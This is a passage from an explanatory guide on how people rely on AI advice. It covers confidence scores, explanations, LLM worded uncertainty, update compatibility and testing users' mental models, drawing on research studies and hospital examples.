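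These participants had an unusually informative signal, though. The distributions that Li and Steyvers used imply that the overconfident AI was right on about 26% of the answers it marked 70% and about 95% of those it marked 80%. The standard AI was right on about 96% of the answers it marked 60%, so its scores weren't calibrated in the ordinary sense either. Participants had to find the score at which accuracy rose sharply, and answers marked 90% were almost always right. The doctor in the earlier example uses a system whose accuracy rises gradually with its scores, and she has to notice that its "90% sure" answers are right only 70% of the time. She also learns outcomes weeks later, whereas the participants learned them at once. Earlier experiments suggest that people who never see outcomes may not learn at all.

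### Reading the score correctly without deciding better

Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, had 72 people predict from census profiles whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. After 20 practice profiles with feedback, each participant judged 40 more, first alone and then with the option of using the AI's answer. Some saw an accurate figure for how many times out of 10 the AI was right about similar people.

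People who saw the AI's confidence scores used its answer more often when its confidence was above 80%, while those who didn't see them relied on it about equally at every confidence level. The scores worked as intended, even for participants who had to choose whether to use the AI's answer without seeing it. But final accuracy did not differ significantly between the two groups.

This happened because the AI was more accurate than participants at every level of confidence. Overall, it was right 75% of the time, while participants were right 65% of the time on their own. When the AI was unsure, the profile was usually hard for people too, so their own answers were no better. When it was sure, people mostly agreed with it already, so the score could change few answers. On average, participants were in the position of someone who is less accurate than the AI on every kind of case and so gains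 nothing from knowing its error boundary.

Zhang and colleagues tried to give some participants an advantage by training an AI without marital status, the most informative feature, and telling these participants that they had information the AI lacked. This made no significant difference. The AI was almost as accurate without the feature (83% against 84% on a general test set), so removing it left few additional errors for people to correct. Each of the eight combinations of conditions also had only nine people, so the experiment could have missed a modest gain.

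### Explanations that persuade

A score doesn't tell the doctor why the system is unsure, so many designers add an explanation, hoping she will notice when the reasoning makes no sense. Bansal and colleagues tested whether adding an explanation helps more than a confidence score alone. They recruited 1,626 people to judge whether beer or book reviews were positive, or to answer logic questions from a law school admission test. They chose the questions so that the AI was about as accurate as people, which left room for a person and the AI together to do better than either alone.

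About 100 people in each condition completed the task. One group saw the AI's answer and its confidence. Other groups also saw an explanation. For reviews, it highlighted the words that supported the answer, and for logic questions, it gave a short argument. On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. People who saw the AI's confidence were right 89% of the time, and those who also saw the highlighted words were right 88% of the time. No kind of explanation, including those written by a person, did significantly better than confidence alone on any of the three tasks.

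On the beer reviews and the logic questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. These effects can easily cancel out. The AI got 42 of the 50 reviews right and 8 wrong. Suppose, for illustration, that an explanation makes people 2 percentage points more likely to accept a right answer and 10 points more likely to accept a wrong one. It would then add 42 × 0.02 = 0.84 correct decisions and remove 8 × 0.10 = 0.80. On the book reviews, however, people who saw explanations did about 5% better when the AI was wrong. Most of its mistakes there were on reviews that nearly everyone found easy, and Bansal and colleagues suggest that seeing such obvious errors made people more careful.

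Explanations may also have added little beyond the confidence score. The AI was right on 18 of the 25 beer reviews with the lowest scores and on 24 of the other 25. Someone who accepted the AI's answers on the higher-scoring half and judged the rest herself, with 82% accuracy, would be right on 24 + 20.5 = 44.5 of the 50 reviews. That is 89%, the same as the result without explanations, though people may be less than 82% accurate on the reviews where the AI's confidence is low.

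Bansal and colleagues also tried an adaptive version that showed words supporting both answers when the AI's confidence was low. People then agreed with the AI less often on those reviews, as intended, but their overall accuracy did not rise significantly.

Explanations can also make people more confident without making them more accurate. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants were right 49.8% of the time after seeing an AI's answer and 48.8% after also seeing its explanation, but their confidence went up. They had been told that the AI was right about 76% of the time.

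### Explanations that make an answer easy to check

Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, argue that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it helps a person verify the AI's answer. Highlighted words in a review show what influenced the AI, but the reader still has to judge the review. A passage quoted from a trusted source can settle a factual question almost immediately. They compare this to problems in computer science whose solutions are slow to find but fast to check.

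The earlier rule for accepting or solving a case can be extended to show when checking pays. Suppose the AI is right 80% of the time and a mistake does as much harm as a correct decision does good. The person is always right on her own, but solving a case costs her 0.5. Accepting is worth 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, and solving is worth 0.5. If she can check the explanation at a cost of κ, and solve the case only when the check fails, her result is

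0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 − κ = 0.9 − κ

provided that the check never misleads her. Checking is then better than accepting if it costs less than 0.3. If reading the explanation takes as much effort as solving the case, checking is the worst option. And if the AI is right 95% of the time, checking pays only when it costs less than 0.075, so people with a very accurate AI have good reason to skip all but the easiest checks.

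*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) tested this idea with mazes. Participants had to find the real exit among four, helped by a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. Some also saw the AI's route highlighted. When its answer was wrong, the route went through a wall.

In the first study, with 340 people, the highlighted route made no clear difference to over-reliance on small and medium mazes. On the largest mazes (50 × 50 squares), people who saw the route accepted fewer of the AI's wrong answers. Following a highlighted line takes less work than solving a maze that large. When Vasconcelos and colleagues replaced the line with written directions ("left, up, right"), people accepted more wrong answers than with the highlighted route. The directions seemed no better than no explanation.

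A small exploratory study made the errors even easier to see by turning the route blue after it crossed a wall. None of the 15 people in that group accepted a wrong answer. In another study, participants accepted fewer wrong answers when they earned 50 cents instead of 1 cent for each correct maze. Over-reliance is therefore at least partly a choice about how much effort to put into checking the AI.

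But these explanations were unusually helpful because every wrong answer came with a visible flaw. Fok and Weld's survey gives some idea of how rare this is. They classified 29 tests of explanations from earlier studies:

| Does the explanation allow verification? | Did people with AI beat both people and AI alone? | Tests |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | 21 |
| No | Yes, but also without explanations | 3 |
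| Yes | Yes | 5 |

The pattern fits their theory perfectly, but they classified tests whose results were already known, so the fit doesn't independently confirm the theory. One of the five successes is also doubtful. Bansal and colleagues had listed that experiment, by Feng and Boyd-Graber on the trivia game Quizbowl, among those without complementary performance because the AI outperformed top players.

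No explanation from the readmission system can prove that a patient will return within 30 days. At best, an explanation can reveal a mistake in the inputs, such as the wrong blood pressure. But an AI that extracts a patient's medicines from a referral letter can display the line where it found each one. The doctor can check that line in seconds, though she would still have to read the rest of the letter to find a medicine the AI had missed.

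### Comparing the AI with the person

To build their displays comparing the AI with the person, Ma and colleagues had to estimate each participant's chance of being right about each case. They didn't want to rely on people's own confidence, which was unrelated to accuracy in their small preliminary study. The link between confidence and accuracy varies between tasks, however. In *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (2020), people were more accurate when they felt more confident, with a moderate correlation of 0.48.

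The estimate took four steps:

1. The participant judged 20 income profiles without help.
2. A program inferred simple rules that would produce most of her answers, such as "if married and over 40, predict high income".
3. She corrected any rules that didn't match how she had decided.
4. For each new profile, the program found the ten most similar past profiles with known incomes and applied her rules to them. The share it got right, adjusted for similarity, was her estimated accuracy.

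The adjustment pulls the estimate towards 50% when the past profiles are not very similar. If her rules are right on eight of ten identical profiles, the estimate is 80%. If all ten are two units away on the scale that Ma and colleagues used, each counts half as much and the estimate falls to 65%. In a test with 30 people, some cases had only one correct judge, either the person or the AI. Comparing this estimate with the AI's confidence identified the correct one in 76% of those cases, compared with 67% when using the AI's confidence alone.

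Ma and colleagues then divided 289 people into five groups, which all judged the same 20 new profiles. The AI was right on 70% of them. The first group worked alone, and the second saw the AI's answer with its confidence. The third saw the AI's estimated accuracy next to their own. In the fourth, the program asked participants to answer first whenever it estimated that they were more accurate than the AI. In the fifth, it hid the AI's answer in those cases and showed only an explanation.

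| Group | Final answers correct |
|---|---|
| Working alone | 72.1% |
| AI's answer and confidence | 72.0% |
| Side-by-side accuracies | 75.8% |
| Answering first when rated above the AI | 76.7% |
| AI's answer hidden when rated above it | 75.4% |

Only the "answering first" group was significantly more accurate than the group that saw the AI's confidence (*p* = 0.027; for the other two, *p* = 0.078). Even there, the gain was less than one extra right answer out of 20. The results depended on whether the AI was confident and whether it was right. The next table compares each new design with showing the AI's confidence:

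| AI's answer | Profiles | Side by side | Answering first | Answer hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident and wrong | 2 | Better | Better | Not significant (*p* = 0.056) |
| Unsure but right | 6 | No clear difference | No clear difference | Worse |
| Unsure and wrong | 4 | No clear difference | Not significant (*p* = 0.088) | Better |
| Confident and right | 8 | No clear difference | No clear difference | No clear difference |

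The top row is the most interesting because a confidence score helps least there. But that row is based on only two profiles, the same two for everyone, so other profiles might give a different result. Hiding the AI's answer protected people from some of its errors but also deprived them of correct answers. A hospital that can't risk losing good advice might prefer to have doctors answer first, although participants found that design more complex to use.

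The estimate of a person's accuracy can also be wrong. Of the 59 people who saw the two figures, 14 doubted that a program could judge their ability, and 5 said a low figure had made them less confident. A doctor who sees an inflated estimate of her own accuracy might override good advice. It would be safer to base the display on her scores from cases she decided without the AI, as described earlier, than on rules inferred from 20 answers.

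### Language models and worded uncertainty

A language model often answers in fluent prose without a confidence score. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), Steyvers and colleagues compared the models' own confidence with people's confidence in the answers. They measured how well each matched accuracy using the expected calibration error, which is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of answers with similar confidence, weighted by group size. If someone is 90% sure of 60 answers and gets 70% of them right, and is 60% sure of 40 others and gets 60% of those right, the error is 0.6 × 20 + 0.4 × 0 = 12 points.

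The models' confidence had much lower error than the confidence of people who read the models' ordinary explanations. On multiple-choice questions, people mostly erred by overestimating how likely the models were to be right. The models' confidence thus contained information about their likely mistakes that their explanations left out. The models are old now, but readers of a newer model face the same problem if its wording doesn't vary with its confidence.

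Showing the model's confidence would help only as far as that confidence is accurate. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Moore (2026) found that current models are overconfident on average, especially on hard tasks, but underconfident on the easiest ones. Users would find this harder to correct than the steady bias in Li and Steyvers's experiment. Suppose answers marked "90% sure" are right 75% of the time on hard questions and 97% of the time on easy ones, and half of these answers are to hard questions. A user who learns only the average, 86%, and accepts any answer that she thinks is at least 80% likely to be right will accept them all, including the hard ones she should override. To avoid this, she would have to learn separate corrections for hard and easy questions.

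Some models express doubt in words, such as "probably" or "I'm not sure". A word of this kind is a signal like any other, and a hospital can find out what it means by counting. It should also ask doctors how often they expect answers with each wording to be right. Here are invented results for the model that extracts medicines:

| Wording | Actually right | Doctors expect |
|---|---|---|
| No expression of doubt | 90% | 97% |
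| "Probably" | 88% | 75% |
| "I'm not sure, but" | 55% | 50% |

Doctors read the last phrase about correctly. "Probably" misleads them, because answers with the word are nearly as reliable as answers without it. Doctors would waste time on the answers that include it and trust the others too much. The hospital could instruct the model to drop the word, or display the measured percentages instead of the wording. It would have to repeat the count for each kind of task, since "probably" might indicate a different level of reliability when the model summarises a diagnosis.

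### Choosing a signal and seeing whether people use it

If a doctor can easily check an AI's answer, the evidence for it is the most useful thing to show her, because she can then judge the answer itself instead of predicting whether the AI is wrong. If she can't check it, a confidence score is better, provided that the hospital has compared the scores with outcomes for each important group of patients. Zhang and colleagues' wording, "correct 7 times out of 10 on individuals similar to this one", at least makes clear what the number refers to. Showing the doctor how her own accuracy compares with the AI's is worth the extra complexity when they are good at different cases and the hospital has enough of her unaided decisions to measure this.

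People may use the same signal very differently. In Bansal and colleagues' experiment, about a quarter of the participants who described using the confidence score had a fixed cut-off, usually between 80% and 100% but in one case 65%. When Ma and colleagues showed people the two estimated accuracies, 19 of 59 said they followed whichever was higher and 15 said they ignored them.

Records of decisions can reveal the same differences. Suppose three doctors are each right about 75% of patients in every group, and they accept the system's advice at these rates (all figures invented):

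| Score and patients | System right | Dr A accepts | Dr B accepts | Dr C accepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 84% | 12% | 15% |
| 90%, most patients | 95% | 86% | 96% | 95% |
| 90%, young with low blood pressure | 40% | 85% | 95% | 20% |

Dr A ignores the score. Dr B relies on it too much, because she trusts a score of 90% even for the kind of patients the system is less accurate for. Dr C combines the score with what she knows about these patients.

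A single summary figure could rank Dr B and Dr C wrongly. *Using Mental Models to Understand the Effect of AI Transparency on Trust*, by Parakh, Bowers and Feigh, proposes to measure reliance by the share of suggestions that a person either accepts when the AI's confidence is high or rejects when it is low. Dr B scores better than Dr C on that measure, although she makes worse decisions. Parakh and colleagues also plan to ask users how confident the AI must be for them to accept a suggestion, and whether it has been wrong while very confident. The second question would help to reveal Dr B's mistake.

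Acceptance can also rise with the score even if doctors ignore it, because the system is surest about easy patients, where doctors already agree with it. To test whether the score affects their decisions, the hospital can have doctors work through past cases, giving their own answer before seeing the system's advice, with the score hidden on a random half. Only the cases where they disagree with the system count. If doctors switch to its answer equally often at every score, whether the score is shown or hidden, the display isn't affecting their decisions. If they switch more often at 90% when the score is shown than when it is hidden, they are using it, and the hospital can then check whether they still do so for young patients with low blood pressure.

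## Keep users' knowledge valid when the AI is updated

A doctor who has learned where the readmission system fails can make worse decisions after the developer replaces it with a more accurate one. Bansal and colleagues give the example of a system that is 95% accurate. After a year, the doctor has learned that she can trust its advice on elderly patients. The developer then installs a version that is 98% accurate but makes errors on elderly patients. Suppose she used to catch all five of the old version's errors per 100 patients. The new version makes only two, but if both concern elderly patients, she accepts them. Bansal and colleagues note that drivers face a similar problem when Tesla updates Autopilot over the air.

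Refusing all updates wouldn't keep her knowledge valid either. *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (Hatherley, 2025) explains that a system can become less accurate when its new cases stop resembling the data it learned from. A hospital's new record-keeping software may format the same information differently, or wealthier people with different illnesses may move into the area. The error boundary can then move even though nobody has updated the system.

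### Local and global compatibility

Software engineers call an update backward compatible if older programs still work with it. Bansal and colleagues apply the idea to mental models. Write *h*₁ for the old version of the AI and *h*₂ for the new one, and let *A*(*x*, *u*) be true if *u* is the right action for case *x*. As before, *m*(*x*) is true if the user trusts the AI on that case. An update is locally compatible with her mental model if, for every *x*,

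[*m*(*x*) and *A*(*x*, *h*₁(*x*))] ⇒ *A*(*x*, *h*₂(*x*))

This condition holds if the new version is right wherever she rightly trusted the old one. New errors on patients for whom she already overrides the system don't break it.

A developer with thousands of users can't track each person's mental model. An update is globally compatible if the new version is right on every case the old one got right, whoever trusted it:

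*A*(*x*, *h*₁(*x*)) ⇒ *A*(*x*, *h*₂(*x*))

Such an update is locally compatible with any mental model, but few real updates are this good. The compatibility score therefore measures how close an update comes:

*C*(*h*₁, *h*₂) = cases both versions get right / cases the old version gets right

The score is 1 if the new version makes no new errors and 0 if it gets every formerly right case wrong. It can't be calculated from the two versions' accuracy alone. If accuracy rises from 80% to 85%, the new version makes 15 errors per 100 cases. The score is 65/80 = 0.81 if the old version got all 15 of those cases right, and 1 if it got them all wrong.

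### What an incompatible update costs

In the assembly-line game, accepting a right label earns the player 4 cents and accepting a wrong one costs 16. The old Marvin is right on 80 of 100 objects, and the player knows which 80.

| | Old Marvin | Incompatible update | Compatible update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right labels | 80 | 85 | 85 |
| Formerly right labels that are now wrong | – | 8 | 0 |
| Compatibility score | – | 0.90 | 1 |
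| Earnings with the old mental model | $3.20 | $1.60 | $3.20 |
| Earnings after relearning | – | $3.40 | $3.40 |

After the incompatible update, the player accepts the same 80 labels as before and earns 72 × 4 − 8 × 16 = 160 cents. Marvin is now also right on 13 of the other 20 objects, but she still overrides its labels for those objects.

Each newly wrong label costs her 20 cents, because she loses the 4 cents she used to earn and pays a 16-cent penalty. Her earnings would reach zero at 16 such labels, which is a compatibility score of 0.80. This matches the accuracy at which accepting any recommendation in this game breaks even, because for a player who knows exactly when the old Marvin was right, the score equals the new Marvin's accuracy on the labels she accepts. Below 0.80, she would do better to press "Compute" every time until she has learned when the new Marvin is right.

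She also has to earn back what she loses while relearning. Suppose she earns $1.60 on the first 100 objects after the update and then knows the new boundary perfectly. She is $1.60 behind what she would have earned with the old Marvin, and she now earns only 20 cents more per 100 objects than she did with it, so she needs another 800 objects to break even. A second incompatible update before then would set her back again.

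### The update experiment

Bansal and colleagues tested this with players who each judged 150 objects. After the 75th, Marvin's accuracy rose from 80% to 85%. For one group, the formula describing which objects Marvin could mislabel stayed the same. For a second group, the update added a condition to the formula, for example changing "blue and square" to "small, blue and square", so Marvin made no new errors. For the third group, the new formula had three parts and included objects that Marvin used to label correctly.

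Players whose Marvin received the incompatible update scored lower than players whose Marvin was never updated, even though the updated Marvin was more accurate. The compatible update raised scores. Performance improved as players learned the original boundary, then levelled off until the update disrupted it. Performance later levelled off again.

The payoffs and the length of the game made this result likely. Over the last 75 rounds, five more right labels per 100 objects are worth at most 75 × 0.05 × 4 = 15 cents, while accepting a single wrong label costs 16 cents, enough to cancel the whole benefit of the better Marvin. Over 1,000 rounds, the benefit could reach $2.00, and a player would have to accept about a dozen wrong labels to cancel it. The experiment is good evidence that people carry an outdated mental model into the new version, but the harm this does depends on the stakes and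 on how long the new version stays in use.

### Retraining on real data

Bansal and colleagues tested whether ordinary retraining produces compatible updates by comparing a classifier trained on 200 examples with another trained on 5,000. They repeated this 500 times for each dataset and type of classifier. They measured performance by the area under the ROC curve, the chance that a classifier ranks a randomly chosen positive case, such as a patient who died, above a randomly chosen negative one.

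| Classifier | Data | Old version | New version | Compatibility score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Reoffending | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| | Credit risk | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.66 |
| | Hospital deaths | 0.68 | 0.77 | 0.40 |
| Neural network | Reoffending | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.53 |
| | Credit risk | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.63 |
| | Hospital deaths | 0.71 | 0.84 | 0.76 |

Every new version was better on average, yet each lost between a quarter and three fifths of the old version's right answers.

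The lowest compatibility score needs careful interpretation. If a new version loses 60% of the old one's right answers, it can be more accurate overall only if the old one was right less than 62.5% of the time. (With old accuracy *a*, the new accuracy is at most 0.4*a* + (1 − *a*), which exceeds *a* only when *a* is below 0.625.) The area under the curve depends only on how a classifier ranks cases, while the compatibility score depends on its yes-or-no answers. The two versions may therefore use different cutoffs between yes and no, in which case part of the incompatibility would be easy to remove. An old version trained on just 200 examples also gets some cases right by luck, and a better version can't be expected to get all of those right too.

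### Penalising new errors

Developers can make compatibility part of training. The usual training penalty, log-loss (*L*), takes no account of the previous version. Bansal and colleagues add a second penalty, called dissonance:

*L*<sub>c</sub> = *L* + λ<sub>c</sub> × *D*

*D*(*x*, *y*, *h*₁, *h*₂) = 1[*h*₁(*x*) = *y*] × *L*(*x*, *y*, *h*₂)

Here *y* is the correct answer, and the bracketed term is 1 if the old version got the case right and 0 otherwise. The number λ<sub>c</sub> sets how much compatibility matters. With λ<sub>c</sub> = 2, an error on a case the old version got right counts three times as much as the same error on a case it got wrong.

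They also tried two variants that compare the new version's probabilities with the old version's instead of with the correct answer. Imitation does this for every case, and strict imitation only for cases the old version got right. The difference shows in the prediction that keeps the extra penalty lowest:

| Old version gave | New-error penalty | Imitation | Strict imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% to the right answer | 100% to the right answer | 70% to the right answer | 70% to the right answer |
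| 70% to a wrong answer | No extra penalty | 70% to the wrong answer | No extra penalty |

Plain imitation therefore pushes the new version to copy the old one's mistakes. Strict imitation avoids this but can still push the new version to match the old one's low confidence.

As Bansal and colleagues raised λ<sub>c</sub> step by step, compatibility at first improved with little loss of performance, but later gains required larger losses. A developer can use the payoffs to decide how much performance to give up for compatibility. Suppose one new Marvin is right on 85 of 100 objects but newly wrong on 8, as before, and another is right on 83 but newly wrong on only 2. A player with the old mental model earns $1.60 per 100 objects with the first and $2.80 with the second. Once she has relearned, she earns $3.40 with the first and $3.32 with the second. If relearning takes 100 objects either way,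 the more accurate version needs another 1,500 to catch up in total earnings.

Compatibility could also tie each new system to its predecessor's limits. This is a serious objection to plain imitation, but less so to the new-error penalty, which protects only the old system's right answers and leaves the new version free to correct every old mistake. Some accuracy is still lost, as the steep part of the curve shows, and this also affects new doctors, who never used the old system and gain nothing from the protection. A hospital with high staff turnover therefore has less reason to favor compatibility than one whose doctors have used the system for years. Developers could also lower λ<sub>c</sub> in later releases, once users have had time to adjust.

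### Updates to language models

Llama 3.1 came out in July 2024, three months after Llama 3. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) compared the 8-billion-parameter versions of both on the same 3,000 questions from the MMLU-Pro test. Llama 3 answered 951 correctly, and Llama 3.1 about 18 fewer. But the new model was wrong on 277 of those 951 questions and right on about 260 others that the old one had missed, so someone who looked only at the averages would miss most of the change.

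Sheng and Lu compared five such pairs of models. Subtracting their flip rates (the share of right answers that became wrong) from 1 gives these compatibility scores:

| Update | Knowledge questions (MMLU-Pro) | School maths (GSM8K) | Harder maths (MATH) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 to Qwen3 | 0.71 | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| Llama 3 to 3.1 | 0.71 | 0.92 | 0.80 |
| Mistral 0.2 to 0.3 | 0.72 | 0.76 | 0.45 |
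| Qwen2 to Qwen2.5 | 0.73 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Gemma 1.1 to 2 | 0.75 | 0.95 | 0.82 |

The Mistral update raised accuracy on the harder maths by 1.8 points, but the updated model failed more than half of the problems the old one had solved. Users can't assume that an update which keeps the old right answers on one kind of task will keep them on another.

The scores for knowledge questions probably exaggerate the disruption. The models had to answer without working through the question, and Llama 3 got less than a third right, so some of its right answers would have been lucky guesses. The old model also tended to be less confident in the answers that changed from right to wrong after the update. When one of these was paired at random with an answer that stayed right, the old model had been less confident in the one that changed 74% to 84% of the time, depending on the update. A user who accepted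 only its confident answers would therefore have lost fewer of them. On HumanEval, a small set of programming tasks, the figure was 44% to 64%, so the old model's confidence was a poor guide to which programs the new one would get wrong.

These models have only 7 to 9 billion parameters, and Sheng and Lu switched off extended reasoning, so the rates don't carry over to the strongest current models. High accuracy limits incompatibility, since a model that is right on 98 of 100 cases can make at most two new errors. Even two can be too many, as the example of the elderly patients shows.

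Sheng and Lu also tried sending the riskiest 10% of requests back to the old model. In each of the three cases they examined, the better warning signal caught 29% to 40% of the lost answers, compared with about 10% for requests chosen at random. But sending a request back also discards the new model's answer, even when it was right. Only one case showed a clear net gain in accuracy, of 1.8 points, and Sheng and Lu had picked the signals after seeing the results. Users would also have to learn two models' errors, as with the combined model described earlier.

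In *MUSCLE*, Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues (2024) instead trained the new model to keep more of the old model's correct answers. Developers often fit a general language model to a particular task by training a small add-on, called an adapter, and they have to train a new one when the general model changes. Echterhoff and colleagues then train the new adapter further, one word fragment at a time. They pull its predictions towards the new model's probabilities where it already predicts the correct fragment, and towards the old model's where it doesn't.

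This cut newly wrong answers by up to 40%. The largest reduction came on a language-understanding task when Llama 2 replaced Llama 1. The researchers counted these answers as a share of all cases, not just those the old model got right. If the old model is right on 80% of cases and 8% of all cases become newly wrong, the compatibility score is 0.90. A 40% reduction would leave 4.8%, for a score of 0.94. In the 100-object example, a player who kept the old mental model would then earn $2.24 instead of $1.60.

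Echterhoff and colleagues also argue that a new model should stay consistent where both versions are wrong, because users may have found ways to cope with familiar mistakes. A change from one wrong answer to another doesn't move the error boundary or lower the compatibility score, but it could still matter to users. Suppose a model that extracts medicines from referral letters always confuses the same two similar drug names, and a doctor has learned to correct them at a glance. If the new version confuses a different pair, she has to learn to spot that mistake too.

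### What users notice

Hatherley calls it "update opacity" when users can't understand how or why an update has changed a system. Showing them the system's reasons may not help much. *Watch Out for Updates* (Wang and Yin, 2023) describes two experiments in which people judged whether mushrooms were poisonous or whether borrowers would default, with an AI that highlighted the two features that mattered most to its prediction. In the mushroom experiment, participants learned after 15 of the 30 cases that the AI was changing. Everyone then got the same predictions, but the highlighted features stayed the same for some participants and nearly all changed for others.

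People noticed the new explanations, but there was no reliable evidence that they followed the AI more or less often. In the loan experiment, where participants had some knowledge of their own, their stated trust and satisfaction changed depending on whether the new explanations fitted that knowledge better or worse than the old ones. Satisfaction at a hospital could therefore rise after an update merely because the explanations look more sensible. Participants never learned whether the predictions were right, and the explanations didn't indicate where the new version would fail, so the experiments don't show how people react to a change in the error boundary itself.

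People were better at judging updates when they saw an example chosen to show how the old and new versions differed. In *Assessing Policy Updates* (Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat, 2025), 280 people corrected a simulated agent that collected coloured balls on a grid and had to avoid lava. After each of five rounds of corrections, the program proposed a new version of the agent. Three groups watched the old and new versions side by side and chose one. The first group saw them on the board they had just corrected, the second on a random board, and the third on the board where the two versions' scores differed most. A fourth group got every update automatically, and only 65% of those updates improved the agent's average score over 18 test boards.

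When an update made the agent worse overall, people who had seen the most different board chose correctly 72.7% of the time, versus 42.0% for those who had seen the familiar board. Both groups knew that updates could do harm. Seeing the familiar board helped more only for judging that board. Participants found the two demonstrations about equally satisfying, which is another reason not to choose between them based on users' preferences.

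The difference is large, but somewhat less certain than the published *p* = 0.0002 suggests, because the analysis seems to treat each choice as independent even though one person made up to five. The participants were also choosing between two versions, whereas the doctor has to decide when to override the only version she has. Showing the case where the versions differ most can also mislead. If an update helps most patients a little but greatly harms a few, an example from those few would make a good update look bad, so doctors need to know how many patients each example represents.

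### A release procedure

Before an update reaches its doctors, a hospital can work out which parts of their knowledge it will break:

1. **Run both versions on the same recent cases with known outcomes**, again leaving out the developers' training cases. If 1% of cases are newly wrong, 300 cases give a 95% chance of including at least one, and finding a pattern takes many more. A language model may give different answers to the same question on different days, so run the old version twice first to see how many answers change without any update.
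2. **List the newly failing cases** and group them by features doctors can see. List the newly right cases as well.
3. **Weight each group by trust.** Multiply the number of newly wrong recommendations by the share of advice that doctors now accept in that group.
4. **Retrain, warn or reteach**, starting with the groups where doctors would accept the most new errors.

Here are invented results for 1,000 patients. The doctors have already learned to distrust the system on young patients with low blood pressure:

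| Patients | Number | Old version right | New version right | Newly wrong | Advice doctors accept | New errors accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old, taking blood thinners | 20 | 19 | 7 | 12 | 85% | 10.2 |
| Young, low blood pressure | 50 | 20 | 45 | 2 | 20% | 0.4 |
| Transferred from another hospital | 40 | 12 | 10 | 8 | 10% | 0.8 |
| Everyone else | 890 | 850 | 875 | 6 | 95% | 5.7 |

Accuracy rises from 90.1% to 93.7%, and the overall compatibility score is 0.97. But for old patients taking blood thinners, where doctors trust the system, the score is only 7/19, or 0.37. The hospital should ask the developer to retrain with a heavier penalty on these cases. If the developer can't fix them in time, a warning should appear beside each such patient, provided that doctors are right about these patients more than 35% of the time, which is the new version's current accuracy on them.

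Doctors learned to override the AI's advice on young patients with low blood pressure, but the new version is right about 90% of them. If doctors are right about 85%, they should now accept its advice, but those who keep overriding it may never find out that it has improved. Reteaching them would add only about two right decisions per 1,000 patients (40 overridden cases × 0.05) and save them some time, so it can wait until the warning about blood thinners is in place. The transferred patients need no action, since doctors already override nearly all the advice on them. The six new errors among everyone else have no common feature that a doctor could learn, so only retraining the AI could remove them.

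All sites should get the new version on the same day if possible. Hatherley notes that copies of one system can start to behave differently when each hospital updates its copy with local data, so a doctor who works at two hospitals may get different advice for identical patients. If sites must run different versions, the screen should show which one is running, and the doctor needs a separate list of weak spots for each version. A hospital that rents a language model from an outside company may have no control over retraining or the date of the change. It can still keep a few hundred of its own cases with known answers and run them through the model again whenever the company announces a new version.

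## Test whether users' mental models are accurate and the team does better

A doctor can learn everything the hospital teaches about the readmission system's weak spot and still accept its advice there, as some crowd workers did when they ignored their own correct notes. Another doctor may override the system on the right patients and then make worse decisions herself. To tell these problems apart, the hospital has to measure three things separately:

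1. **Beliefs.** Each doctor sees past cases that nobody used in the lessons and states the chance that the system is right about each one.
2. **Behaviour.** On a second set of cases, she makes her own decision, sees the system's recommendation and then makes a final decision.
3. **Results.** A colleague compares her final decisions with the outcomes, and with how well she and the system would each have done alone on the same cases.

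The first two steps need different cases, because a doctor who has just predicted that the system will be wrong about a patient may be unusually suspicious of its advice on that patient.

### Score predictions of the AI's errors

The Brier score is a simple way to score a stated probability. It is the squared difference between the probability and the result, which counts as 1 if the system was right and 0 if it was wrong. A doctor who says there is a 90% chance the system is right gets a penalty of 0.01 if it was right and 0.81 if it was wrong. She can't lower her average penalty by exaggerating. If she believes the chance is *q* and states *p*, she expects a penalty of *q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*², which is smallest when *p* = *q*.

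Suppose the system is right about 80 of 100 test patients. It is right about 8 of the 20 in its weak spot and 72 of the other 80. Four doctors might make these predictions:

| What the doctor knows | Prediction in the weak spot | Prediction elsewhere | Average penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusts the system too much everywhere | 95% | 95% | 0.183 |
| Only its overall accuracy | 80% | 80% | 0.160 |
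| Roughly where it is weak | 60% | 85% | 0.130 |
| Its accuracy in both groups | 40% | 90% | 0.120 |

Even the last doctor gets 0.12, because she can't predict which patients in each group the system will get wrong. So the useful range is from 0.16 to 0.12, and the third doctor has covered three quarters of it.

A short test won't show the difference reliably. The last doctor's expected lead over the second reaches twice its standard error only after about 93 cases, or about 47 if half the cases come from the weak spot.

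The timing of her prediction also matters. An experienced doctor who has already seen the recommendation may recognize that it is absurd, which is a valuable skill but different from knowing in advance when the AI is likely to be wrong. The hospital can ask for half the predictions before she sees the recommendation and half after. If she does well only on those she makes after, she is probably judging individual answers and has not learned the error boundary.

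Her predictions for similar groups of patients show what kind of mistake she is making. If she also gives low figures for young patients with normal blood pressure, her rule is too broad.

### Count right and wrong advice separately

Acceptance rates can hide whether a doctor tells good advice from bad. Here are two doctors who each saw 100 recommendations, 80 of them correct:

| | First doctor | Second doctor |
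|---|---|---|
| Correct recommendations accepted | 70 of 80 (87.5%) | 64 of 80 (80%) |
| Wrong recommendations accepted | 10 of 20 (50%) | 16 of 20 (80%) |
| All recommendations accepted | 80% | 80% |

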